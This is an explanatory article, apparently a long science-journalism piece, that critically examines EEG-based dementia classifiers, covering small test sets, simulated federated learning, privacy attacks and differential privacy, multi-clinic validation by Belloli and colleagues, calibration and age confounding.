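The swap also matters for the release's claim that the system is no longer a "black box". Khan and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score, and drew separate graphs for each diagnosis. If those graphs are also mislabeled, a doctor who looks up the explanation for FTD will read the one for healthy people. Even with correct labels, SHAP can only show which bands the network relied on, not whether those bands reflect dementia. The network relied mostly on the zaeta and beta bands, while delta and alpha, where the best-known slowing in Alzheimer's disease appears, contributed very little.

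### Eighteen people in the test set

The second paper has a better test. In *Privacy–preserving dementia classification from EEG via hybrid–fusion EEGNetv4 and federated learning*, Umair, Khan and colleagues (2025) report that they divided the 88 people into 56 for training, 14 for validation and 18 for testing before using their segments. Their network has only 1,609 parameters. It processes a four-second segment, then applies three classifiers. The first uses averages over the whole segment, the second gives more weight to informative moments, and the third uses both sets of features. The final score is the average of the three.

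The network reached a balanced accuracy of 97.1% on the test segments, which is the average of the shares of Alzheimer's, frontotemporal and healthy segments it labelled correctly. This result came from the version trained in the ordinary way, with all the data in one place. The release mistakenly gave it for the privacy-preserving version, which scored 96.9%, though the difference is trivial.

The small number of people matters much more. The test set has 7,294 segments, but they are not independent because each person contributed about 400. If they were independent, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 points. A clinic needs to know how often the classifier is right about a new person, and the test includes only 18 new people.

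Umair and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 people the network classified correctly. Suppose it got all of them right. If the true accuracy for new people is *p*, the chance of 18 correct answers in a row is *p* multiplied by itself 18 times. The lower end of the usual exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%:

*p*¹⁸ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/18) ≈ 0.815

A perfect result would therefore be compatible with a true accuracy from about 81% to 100%. At the lower end, the classifier would misclassify nearly one new patient in five. The test is even less informative for FTD because it included only five people with the disease, and five correct answers out of five would give an interval from 48% to 100%.

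The choice of people also affected the result. In Umair and colleagues' four-fold test, again split by person, accuracy ranged from 91.35% to 96.35%, with a mean of 94.2%. The main test's 97.1% is higher than the best of the four folds, so that test probably used a favourable set of people, though Umair and colleagues regard the four-fold results as close to 97.1% and as evidence that the network learned general patterns. Choosing between designs may have raised the 97.1% further, because they compared their way of combining classifiers with three others on the same 18 people. The others scored 80.3%, 89.7% and 92.4%.

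Even 94.2% is surprisingly high, since Miltiadous and colleagues found a mean of 70% for the three-group task among the strictest AHEPA studies. They ran their search eight days after Umair and colleagues published, but Umair's paper is not among the 46 they rated. Umair and colleagues do not explain why their network did so much better than the others.

For all six networks in the paper, the share of segments recognised for each diagnosis differed by no more than a percentage point between the validation and test sets. For FTD, one network recognised 79% in validation and 80% in the test, another 99% in both, and the final model 94% in both. The validation set had four people with FTD and the test set had five others, so a network would be expected to do noticeably better on one set than on the other. Such close agreement would be normal if both sets contained segments from the same people.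 However, healthy people supplied 29% of the validation segments and 36% of the test segments, which fits a split by person rather than a random split of segments. A list of the participants in each set would show which split was used, and since the recordings are public, others could then repeat the test.

### Five hospitals made from one

The release's privacy claim rests on federated learning, in which several institutions train one model and exchange its parameters instead of their recordings. Umair and colleagues used the most common version, federated averaging:

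1. A central server creates a network and sends a copy of its parameters to every participating site, called a client.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own EEG segments. In this study, each went through its segments ten times.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back to the server. The recordings stay where they are.
4. The server averages the copies, parameter by parameter, and sends the result out again.

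Umair and colleagues repeated this for 20 rounds with five clients. Their server gave each client equal weight:

new parameter = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅) ÷ 5

*Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026) gives the more general rule of weighting each hospital by its amount of data. If a hospital with 80 patients returns 0.2 for a parameter and one with 20 patients returns 0.6, the plain average is 0.40 and the weighted average is 0.28. When clients hold equal amounts of data, as in this study, the two rules give the same result.

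Umair and colleagues created the five clients by dividing up segments of the AHEPA recordings, not by using separate hospitals, and they did not keep each patient's segments together. Their paper lists almost identical numbers of training segments from people with Alzheimer's disease for each client: 1,820, 1,820, 1,819, 1,819 and 1,819. Recordings differ in length, so assigning whole patients to clients would be unlikely to give such equal numbers. The validation data prove that patients were split, because they include only four people with FTD, yet all five clients have 318 or 319 of their segments. At least one of those four people must have segments in more than one client, and the same is true of the four healthy people. Every patient's segments were probably spread over all five clients.

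This split makes the federated task unrealistically easy, although it doesn't inflate the accuracy as a leaky test would, because Umair and colleagues had set the 18 test people aside first. Each client had the same mix of diagnoses, the same EEG machine and probably the same patients, so the five copies of the network were trained on similar data. Real hospitals differ in all these ways, and averaging the copies can then work much less well. The test results for individual clients, between 96% and 98%, are not independent confirmations, because each comes from a fifth of the segments of the same 18 people. Umair and colleagues acknowledge that real federations have unbalanced data and few clients.

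Other researchers have divided EEG data without splitting any one person's recordings. In *SAFE* (2026), a study of brain–computer interfaces, each client is one person. In a network of real hospitals, two hospitals may still hold data from the same patient. Sadiq and Toorani point out that such duplicates give some patients more influence on the model than others. They suggest that hospitals sending data to a shared server all use the same secret key to turn each patient's identity number into a code, so that duplicates match without anyone sending the number itself.

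### What model updates can reveal

Federated learning offers some protection because no central copy of the recordings exists for an intruder to steal or an employee to misuse, and the hospitals do not have to trust each other with raw data. But the parameters that leave a hospital depend on its patients' recordings, and someone who sees them may be able to infer information about those recordings. The server is usually considered the likely attacker. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey, describes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure correctly but is also used to extract information from the updates.

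Gradient inversion does this most directly. During training, a computer calculates a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. In the simplest kind of network layer, the gradient for a weight is the input multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for the added constant is the error signal alone. If the input is 3 and the error signal is 0.2, the two gradients are 0.6 and 0.2. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to recover the input.

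Training normally combines many examples, which mixes their inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that with the right scaling, the combined gradient of such a layer is a weighted average of the inputs, which narrows down what those inputs could have been. Most attacks are less direct. The attacker invents an input, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until its gradient matches the real one.

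These attacks have become stronger. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) reconstructed 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a standard collection by observing a single round of an honestly trained network. An attacker who could alter the network recovered more than 90% even from batches of several hundred. The reconstructions were exact and included each image's label, which in a dementia study would be the diagnosis.

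These results do not apply directly to the network of Umair and colleagues. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi worked with images and tables, not EEG, and their clients sent the gradient of one batch. In federated averaging, a client sends the combined result of many training steps, nearly 1,400 in this case, because each client went through about 4,400 segments ten times in batches of 32. The network's small size also makes reconstruction harder, since an update contains only 1,609 numbers, too few to determine exactly an arbitrary segment of 9,728 (19 electrodes with 512 samples each). However, an attacker could collect updates over all 20 rounds, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds among the known extensions of the attack.

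An attacker may be able to learn private information without the recording, by using membership inference to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. If the model was trained at memory clinics, a positive result would reveal that the person had been examined there or had volunteered for a dementia study. Membership inference requires far less information than reconstructing a recording, so a small network offers less protection against it than against reconstruction.

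Umair and colleagues did not test attacks on their own model updates, and their experiments used no formal privacy guarantee. Their introduction describes federated learning as sharing only encrypted updates, but in their method clients return the parameters with no encryption step. Encrypting the updates in transit would protect them from eavesdroppers but not from the server, which has to read them. The recordings were already public, so the experiment did not protect any patient's privacy. Simulating a federation with public data is a reasonable way to begin, but it does not support the release's "privacy-safe" claim. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* simulated gradient inversion and membership inference against a federation that trains on MRI and CT scans, as well as a malicious hospital that corrupts its own training data.

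### What stronger protection costs

One common safeguard, secure aggregation, hides each hospital's update from the server. Suppose hospital A wants to report a change of 0.30 in some parameter and hospital B a change of 0.10. They secretly agree on a random number, say 5.00. A adds it and sends 5.30, and B subtracts it and sends −4.90. Neither figure alone reveals anything useful to the server, but their sum is still 0.40, which is all it needs for the average.

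Sadiq and Toorani have already tried this with clinical EEG in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026). They describe a system that can recover when a hospital drops out halfway, which would otherwise leave a random number uncancelled, and that lets participants verify the total. These protections require extra computation and communication. They also make it harder to notice a hospital that sends faulty or malicious updates, because nobody sees individual updates. The total remains visible, so if there are only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update to obtain the other's.

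Differential privacy limits what even the total can reveal, by adding random noise. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one patient's data. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. Ignoring δ, one patient's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. An attacker who sees the model can therefore learn little about whether that patient took part, whatever method they use.

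The guarantee must cover all of a patient's data, which is easy to get wrong with EEG. If a procedure protects single segments with ε = 0.1, a person with 400 segments is guaranteed only ε = 40, which is practically no protection. Splitting a patient's data between hospitals causes a similar problem. If five hospitals each hold part of someone's data and each guarantees ε = 1 for its own part, the combined guarantee may be as weak as ε = 5, which allows that person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 148. A federation with clients like those of Umair and colleagues would have to account for this.

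Differential privacy reduces accuracy, especially for small datasets. If researchers published the average relative alpha power of the 56 people in the training set, one person could shift it by at most 1/56, or 0.018, and with ε = 1 the standard method would add noise of about that size. For 5,600 people, the noise would be a hundred times smaller. An error of 0.018 is tolerable for a single average, but each client in the federated study sent 1,609 parameters in each of 20 rounds, and one privacy guarantee would have to cover them all.

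Sadiq and Toorani applied differential privacy to clinical EEG by adding noise to each patient's features instead of to model updates. They found that it could be built into the processing, but the type of noise, the privacy settings and the assumed influence of one patient strongly affected how useful the data remained. For one of the two types of noise, they derived the levels required for a full guarantee separately from the levels they tested, so the tested levels may not provide that guarantee. They left testing the protected data against dedicated attacks to future work.

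Noise could be especially harmful where the signs of disease are faint. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, a review of brain-tumour imaging, warns that too much noise may hide subtle features of a tumour, and the slight EEG slowing in early dementia would probably be just as vulnerable. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* tries to limit the harm by adjusting the protection to how much a real attack can recover from each image. At the same level of risk, its models performed 13.5% better on average than those using the best existing methods. Nobody has shown how much accuracy the model of Umair and colleagues would keep with either kind of noise, so the release's phrase "despite the privacy protection" describes a trade-off the study did not measure.

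### How the claims spread

News sites repeated the release's claims. BOL News' *AI breakthrough could enable early dementia accuracy* described "remarkable accuracy" and said the system gives doctors a transparent diagnosis. The trade site Medical Device Network repeated the 80% and 97% figures and the statement that providers can train the system without sharing patient data. Like the release, neither article mentions that the recordings came from 88 people at one hospital, or that the collaborating providers were simulated.

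The wording also became more definite. Örebro University wrote in its headline that the technology "can provide" a diagnosis. By 23 December, HospiMedica International's headline, *EEG-Based AI Technology Accurately Diagnoses Alzheimer’s and Dementia* (2025), presented diagnosis as something the technology already does. HospiMedica, many of whose readers work in hospitals, also reported that the second model kept its accuracy "while ensuring patient privacy". Readers had to open the second paper to learn that its test set contained 18 people.

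In the release, Muhammad Hanif of Örebro University, a co-author of both papers, says the researchers plan to use larger and more diverse datasets and to add vascular and Lewy body dementia, while strictly protecting patient data. Umair and colleagues also intend to study clients that differ from one another as real hospitals do, which will require recordings from at least one more hospital.

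## One classifier tested at clinics in five countries

In July 2026, Belloli and colleagues published a test of how well an EEG classifier works at new clinics, using recordings from people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Turkey. The classifier ranked Alzheimer's patients above healthy people almost as well at new clinics as at those that supplied its training data. It was much weaker at detecting mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and at telling one dementia from another. Even for Alzheimer's disease, the numbers of missed patients and false alarms varied widely between clinics.

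### Six cohorts

The paper gives the number of centres as five in one place and six in another because Chile supplied two cohorts. The two cohorts had separate ethics approvals and different sampling rates, and they count as two centres in the tests.

| Cohort | Electrodes | Samples per second | Healthy | MCI | Alzheimer's | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 128 | 2,048 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 24 |
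| Chile 1 | 128 | 2,048 | 27 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Chile 2 | 128 | 1,024 | 30 | 0 | 38 | 16 |
| Turkey | 32 | 500 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Colombia | 64 | 1,024 | 66 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 21 | 200 | 91 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

These numbers add up to 764 people, but the paper's text gives 739: 294 healthy, 156 with MCI, 249 with Alzheimer's disease and 40 with FTD. The published results match the larger count. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 25, which is too small to affect the main findings.

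No cohort includes all four groups. The Argentine cohort has no healthy people, the Colombian cohort has nobody with dementia, and only the Turkish cohort includes both people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease. This limited which comparisons the researchers could test at more than one centre.

### Ninety-two numbers per person

Everyone had their eyes closed during the recording. Belloli and colleagues ran all the files through the same automatic software, which kept frequencies between 0.5 and 45 Hz, converted every recording to 250 samples a second and cut it into segments. The software rejected bad segments and electrodes, measured each voltage relative to the average of all electrodes, and estimated the signal at any rejected electrode from its neighbours. The average share of segments it rejected ranged from 1% to 15% across sites.

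The researchers computed 23 markers of three kinds from the cleaned signal. Spectral markers measure power in the frequency bands. A second kind measures how irregular the signal is, for example by how much it can be compressed. Connectivity markers measure how much can be learned about the pattern at one electrode from the pattern at another.

A marker such as alpha power has a value for every electrode in every segment. The software first combined the values across electrodes, using either the mean or the standard deviation, which measures how much the marker varies across the scalp. It then combined the results across segments, using either a mean that leaves out extreme values or the standard deviation, which measures how much the marker varies over time. Two choices at each step give four summaries per marker, so the 23 markers give 92 features.

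A recording from 21 electrodes therefore produces the same 92 features as one from 128. Each person is also a single example, which rules out the leak that produced the false 99.8% accuracy in Santa Monica. However, the features no longer show where on the scalp the activity occurred.

Belloli and colleagues used a random forest classifier with the software's default settings. They chose not to tune it, because tuning on small, varied groups can fit a model to the peculiarities of those groups. Tuning might have raised accuracy, but they wanted to know how well the features transfer.

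### Why pooled tests can mislead

The researchers tested the classifier in three ways:

1. Within a centre, they trained it on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating until everyone had been tested.
2. In the pooled test they did the same with people from several centres mixed together.
3. In the leave-one-centre-out test they trained it on all the available centres except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each centre.

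They repeated each test 500 times, and another 500 times with shuffled diagnoses to measure what chance alone would produce.

The classifier has already been trained on other people from every centre in the pooled test, so the test is less demanding than its varied data make it look. This is a problem when the share of patients differs between centres. Suppose clinic A supplies 90 patients and 10 healthy people, clinic B supplies 10 patients and 90 healthy people, and only clinic A's recordings contain a faint electrical hum. A model that labels everyone with the hum as ill and everyone else as healthy would be right for 90% of people without using any sign of disease. At a third clinic with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, it would give everyone the same label and be right half the time.

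Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, collected EEG recordings from 411 healthy people and 416 patients with depression at seven sites. Two sites had only healthy people, while another had 216 patients and three healthy people. Guessing the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be correct for 754 of the 827 people, or 91%. The best existing models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80 at sites in their training data and 0.53 at unseen sites, where random guessing would give 0.50. Most of the data came from identical equipment, so using the same equipment at every clinic would not necessarily solve the problem. At one site, staff had recorded the patients and the healthy people in different periods, so any change in conditions between the two periods could also reveal the diagnosis.

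Processing recordings in the same way reduces the traces of equipment but may not remove them. Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, studied overnight recordings of brain, heart and muscle activity from a sleep centre in Parma, Italy. They tried to identify the recording system from the signal features of 15 healthy people, six recorded on the centre's main system and nine on others. The AUC was 1.000 before they converted the recordings to a common format and 0.852 afterwards. Two stricter conversions left more of the trace, with AUCs of 0.963 and 0.926. The group was very small, but the result suggests that filtering and resampling may not make recordings interchangeable. Belloli and colleagues checked that signal quality did not differ systematically between diagnostic groups, but their main results do not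 include a test of whether the 92 features still identify the centre. They have published the features, so other researchers could run that test.

As an important safeguard, they calculated the AUC in their pooled test separately for each centre. A model that only recognised the Brazilian equipment would give all the Brazilians similar scores, so it could not rank the Brazilian patients above the healthy Brazilians. They also seem to have used only cohorts that contained both groups being compared. For instance, when they tested MCI against healthy people in Turkey, they trained on data from Colombia alone, although data from healthy people in Chile and Brazil were available.

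A classifier does not always do worse at an unseen site. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* (2026), a brain-imaging study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, reports 74.80% accuracy in a pooled test and an average of 76.54% at five sites, each left out of training in turn. That average excludes two sites with only healthy participants, where a model that labelled everyone healthy would score 100%. With those sites included, the average is 74.94%, about the same as in the pooled test.

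### Alzheimer's disease at an unseen clinic

Four cohorts included both Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The table gives the AUC for all three tests. It also compares sensitivity and specificity in the within-centre test with the values when the centre was left out of training. The specificities were calculated from the average counts in the paper.

| Cohort | AUC within | AUC pooled | AUC unseen | Sensitivity, within → unseen | Specificity, within → unseen |
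|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 54% → 21% | 78% → 98% |
| Chile 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81% → 88% | 59% → 53% |
| Turkey | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 73% → 64% | 77% → 78% |
| Brazil | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 63% → 86% | 75% → 44% |

The AUC fell noticeably only in Turkey, the largest cohort, whose removal also left the smallest training set. At every centre it was higher than would be expected with shuffled diagnoses. But the results for single centres are less precise than they look. The paper reports an AUC of 0.72 ± 0.03 for Chile 1 in the leave-one-centre-out test, where the ± reflects only the randomness in building the forest. With 19 patients and 27 healthy people, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.87.

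The sensitivity and specificity are much less reassuring. When the researchers left out Chile 1, the classifier missed 15 of its 19 patients and raised almost no false alarms. When they left out Brazil, it found 67 of the 78 patients but also flagged 51 of the 91 healthy people. At the Brazilian rates, a clinic where 10% of the people tested had Alzheimer's disease would flag about 59 of every 100 people, of whom nine would have the disease.

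Such changes do not affect the AUC if the scores stay in the same order. If every score at a clinic is 0.2 too high, for example, the AUC is the same but many more healthy people exceed the cut-off. Scores seem to have been too low in Chile 1 and too high in Brazil. The proportion of people with Alzheimer's disease in the training group is an unlikely cause, since it was about half in both cases, if the researchers used only the four cohorts in the table. The make of the equipment is not an obvious cause either, because Chile 1 and Chile 2 used systems from the same manufacturer and their scores shifted in opposite directions. The patients may have differed in how ill they were, but the paper does not establish the cause.

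Most of this problem did not show up in the pooled test. For Brazil, both tests gave an AUC of 0.79, but the pooled test produced 30 false alarms and the leave-one-centre-out test produced 51. The pooled training data included other Brazilians, so the forest could adjust to how their recordings differed. A clinic that bought the finished classifier would not have this advantage unless someone first adjusted the cut-off using local patients whose diagnoses were known.

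### Platt scaling

Belloli and colleagues also wanted the scores to work as probabilities, so they used Platt scaling, which converts each score with an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*A* × score + *B*))

A computer chooses *A* and *B* to fit the diagnoses of people who were not used to train the forest. Suppose the forest is overconfident and the best fit is *A* = −4 and *B* = 2. A score of 0.9 then becomes a probability of 0.83, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.17, and 0.5 stays the same. As long as *A* is negative, higher scores still give higher probabilities, so using the same curve for every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

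When the classifier distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, Platt scaling made practically no difference at any centre. Belloli and colleagues conclude that the forest's scores were already well calibrated. Earlier research makes this plausible for familiar centres. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that bagged trees, which are closely related to random forests, give well-calibrated probabilities without correction. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) report in *Random Forest Calibration* that a well-tuned forest does at least as well as the leading correction methods.

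The conclusion is too generous for unseen centres. The paper measures calibration error as the average squared gap between the forest's probabilities and perfectly calibrated ones. A table caption instead describes the gap from the actual diagnoses, but that would give far larger values than those reported. The error rounds to 0.00 within Chile 1 and within Brazil, but rises to 0.04 and 0.03 when these centres are left out. Because the gaps are squared, these values correspond to typical errors of about 20 and 17 percentage points. A doctor in Chile might see a 30% chance of Alzheimer's disease when the true chance was 50%.

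Platt scaling could not correct this, because the researchers had to fit the curve with people from the training centres. The curve can remove overconfidence that those centres share with the new one, but it cannot correct for a new clinic where all the scores are too low. Refitting it would require local patients with known diagnoses.

Good calibration also does not make a classifier useful. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that a model can be calibrated even if it gives everyone the overall frequency of the disease, regardless of its input. For MCI in Turkey, where 100 of the 198 people being compared had the condition, such a model would give everyone a probability of 51%. When Turkey was the unseen centre, Platt scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error for MCI, but the AUC was only 0.57. The corrected probabilities may be accurate mainly because they are all close to one half.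 When Colombia was the unseen centre, the calibration error was 0.12, a typical gap of about 35 percentage points, and Platt scaling did not reduce it.

### Mild cognitive impairment and frontotemporal dementia

An early-detection test has to recognise mild cognitive impairment, and doctors at a memory clinic also need to know which type of dementia a patient has. The classifier did much worse at both tasks than at detecting established Alzheimer's disease.

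| Comparison | Cohort | AUC within | AUC pooled | AUC unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI against healthy | Turkey | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| MCI against healthy | Colombia | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MCI against Alzheimer's | Turkey | 0.60 | – | – |
| FTD against healthy | Chile 2 | 0.63 | – | – |
| FTD against Alzheimer's | Argentina | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| FTD against Alzheimer's | Chile 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

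In Colombia, the classifier could not distinguish people with MCI from healthy people even when it was trained there. In Turkey, it had some success when trained and tested at the same centre, and the pooled test suggested that this success would continue. But when the researchers trained it only on Colombians and tested it on Turkish people, the AUC fell to 0.57, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.11). It flagged 80% of the Turkish people with MCI, but also 74% of the healthy ones.

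Belloli and colleagues take the 0.57 as a sign that the Colombian recordings contain useful patterns, since a classifier trained on them did better in Turkey than in Colombia. This is weak support, because chance could easily produce the same result. It would also be wrong to attribute the whole fall from 0.69 to a change of clinic. The pooled test used more people, most of them Turkish, whereas leaving out one of only two centres meant training on the other alone, in this case on 120 people whose two groups the classifier could barely tell apart.

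The MCI label may also limit how well any EEG test can perform. Some people with MCI later develop Alzheimer's dementia, while others remain stable for years. Suppose half of an MCI group has EEG changes that a classifier detects perfectly, and the other half has recordings just like those of healthy people. The AUC for the whole group would be 0.75, because the classifier would rank patients in the first half above healthy people every time and patients in the second half above them half the time. A classifier with a low AUC for MCI could therefore still be good at detecting the patients who have early Alzheimer's disease. Researchers would need biomarker results or several years of follow-up to check this, and this study had neither.

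The classifier distinguished MCI from Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.60, which was significantly better than chance (p = 0.04) but of little practical use. It classified about half of the Alzheimer's patients as having MCI.

The AUC of 0.63 for FTD against healthy people is described as statistically robust in the text, but its p-value in the table is 0.12. The classifier recognised an average of three of the 16 FTD patients. It did no better than chance at distinguishing FTD from Alzheimer's disease in either cohort. Within Chile 2, about 69% of the people it labelled as having Alzheimer's disease had it, but so did 70% of all the patients (38 of 54). It correctly identified fewer than two of the 16 people with FTD.

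One likely reason, which Belloli and colleagues also suggest, is that averaging across electrodes hides whether the slowing is limited to the front and sides of the head, as it often is in FTD. The AHEPA studies that used separate electrodes distinguished the two dementias better, but they tested people from a single hospital, so it is unclear whether the location of the slowing would be as useful elsewhere. Forty people with FTD in two cohorts are also too few to show that EEG cannot tell the two dementias apart.

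### Does the classifier detect Alzheimer's disease or age?

Belloli and colleagues argue that their classifier detects effects of Alzheimer's disease rather than local peculiarities of the recordings. Their main evidence is that its AUC stayed steady at unseen centres. The classifier also ranked people in much the same order whether or not their own centre had been in the training data, which was not true for MCI or FTD. More uneven theta power across the scalp and less variable alpha power, the features that mattered most, both raised the score for Alzheimer's disease, which fits what doctors have long observed. The results mostly held when the researchers cut every group to 16 people, so the large cohorts alone do not explain them.

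This is good evidence that the classifier isn't relying on a quirk of one clinic. It is weaker evidence that the classifier detects the disease itself, because a classifier can learn some other difference between patients and healthy people in Turkey and use it successfully in Brazil. Age is the obvious candidate, since the Alzheimer's patients were older than the healthy people in all four cohorts, by 20 years in Brazil.

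The published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how well age alone would separate the groups. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, then

AUC from age ≈ Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each group's age, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Comparison | Difference in mean age | Estimated AUC from age alone | AUC from EEG within centre |
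|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's against healthy, Chile 1 | 4.0 years | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Alzheimer's against healthy, Chile 2 | 6.6 years | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Alzheimer's against healthy, Turkey | 8.7 years | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Alzheimer's against healthy, Brazil | 20.3 years | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| MCI against healthy, Turkey | 8.0 years | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| MCI against healthy, Colombia | 3.3 years | 0.64 | 0.52 |

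In Brazil, age would probably have separated the groups better than the EEG did. The same is true of MCI in both cohorts, and EEG had some success only in the cohort with the large age difference. The classifier did not have people's ages, but EEG changes with age, and Belloli and colleagues report that older people received higher scores for Alzheimer's disease. Ifat and colleagues found a similar problem in their sleep data, where a model given only age reached a balanced accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.572 for their best model using the recordings.

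The classifier probably detects something related to Alzheimer's disease beyond age. In Chile 1, which had the smallest age difference of the four Alzheimer's comparisons, the EEG distinguished patients from healthy people better than age alone would be expected to. Belloli and colleagues also removed the linear effects of age, sex and education from both the classifier's scores and the cognitive test results. People with higher scores for Alzheimer's disease still tended to do worse on the MMSE and on tests of word fluency, working memory and naming. For MCI, no such association remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The published AUCs do not show how much of the classifier's performance is independent of age. A comparison between patients and healthy people of the same age would give a better estimate.

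### People the study left out

Belloli and colleagues conclude that EEG could support dementia screening in diverse clinical settings. Their participants came from more varied places than those in most EEG studies, but were still volunteers in research cohorts with fairly clear diagnoses. The network behind the Argentine and Chilean cohorts advertised for participants through its own centres and on social media, according to *The BrainLat project, a multimodal neuroimaging dataset of neurodegeneration from underrepresented backgrounds* (Prado, Medel and colleagues, 2023). Healthy volunteers had to score above 25 on the MMSE and have no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. Patients needed a score of at least 14 and a clinical diagnosis of mild or moderate disease, supported by brain imaging where necessary.

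The network also excluded patients who had had a stroke, met the criteria for another type of dementia, or had vitamin B12 deficiency or a clearly underactive thyroid. The last two conditions can impair memory and are treatable. These exclusions make sense for studying one disease at a time, but they remove many of the patients who are hard to diagnose. A clinic that used the classifier for screening would see such patients, and the results from these cohorts cannot show whether it would label them as having Alzheimer's disease.

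## Methods meant to make a classifier work at new sites

The classifier that Belloli and colleagues tested in five countries would have needed different cut-offs in Chile and Brazil. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid such local corrections. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods and groups them by whether they require recordings from the new clinic. Domain adaptation uses some of the clinic's recordings, with or without diagnoses, while researchers are still building the model, whereas domain generalisation uses none.

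A clinic can use a generalised model immediately. Adaptation requires the clinic to first record a group of patients and have someone adjust the model, and the clinic should then test the adjusted model on other patients.

### What each method assumes

Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, use a standard inequality from learning theory to explain why accuracy falls at a new site:

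error at the new site ≤ error at the training sites + difference between the two sets of recordings + λ

The last term, λ, covers errors that no single model could avoid at both sites, for instance because the same EEG pattern goes with different diagnoses. Most methods try to shrink the middle term, but this may increase λ, which nobody can measure at a new clinic without local diagnoses.

Statistical harmonisation works on the features. In its simplest form, every site's values get the same average and spread:

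corrected value = (value − site average) ÷ site standard deviation

If one hospital's amplifier makes every reading 10% too high, this removes the error. More complex versions work inside a neural network. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026) lists Deep CORAL, which matches how features vary together, and a method based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. All of these methods need a batch of recordings from the new clinic but no diagnoses, and they work best if the sites have a similar mix of patients.

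Adversarial training uses two networks. The first turns a recording into features and predicts the diagnosis, while the second tries to identify the site from those features. Researchers train the first network to reduce

diagnosis error − weight × site-identification error

so it gains whenever the second network gets the site wrong. If the second network ends up no better than chance, the features contain little trace of the site. *Group Feature Learning and Domain Adversarial Neural Network for aMCI Diagnosis System* (2021) applies this to a form of mild cognitive impairment that mainly affects memory. It reports better results than standard methods on three datasets, but the training used unlabelled recordings from the test group. A clinic's next patient would not have taken part in the adaptation, so accuracy for that patient could be lower.

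The third approach is to pretrain a network on a large pool of recordings, usually without diagnoses, then train it further on a smaller set of diagnosed patients. It relies on the pool being varied enough to include conditions like those at the new clinic.

| Method | What the new clinic must supply | Possible on the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation with the clinic's own averages | Recordings without diagnoses | No |
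| Adversarial training that includes the clinic | Recordings without diagnoses | No |
| Adversarial training on the original sites only | Nothing | Yes |
| Pretraining, then further training at the clinic | Recordings with diagnoses | No |
| Ordinary training on several sites | Nothing | Yes |

### When removing the site removes the disease

Suppose relative theta power averages 0.30 in patients and 0.20 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. Using identical equipment, hospital A records 90 patients and 10 healthy people, and hospital B records 10 patients and 90 healthy people. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.25 classifies about 84% of people correctly at both hospitals.

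A researcher who does not know that the two hospitals use identical equipment subtracts each hospital's average, which is 0.29 at A and 0.21 at B.

| Average theta power | Hospital A, before → after | Hospital B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.30 → +0.01 | 0.30 → +0.09 |
| Healthy people | 0.20 → −0.09 | 0.20 → −0.01 |

Most patients are at A, where they now average +0.01, and most healthy people are at B, where they average −0.01. The best single cut-off is zero, and it classifies only 62% of people correctly. The two sites' averages had differed only because of the disease, and the correction removed that difference as if it were an equipment fault. If A had recorded only patients and B only healthy people, both groups would average zero and theta power would be useless.

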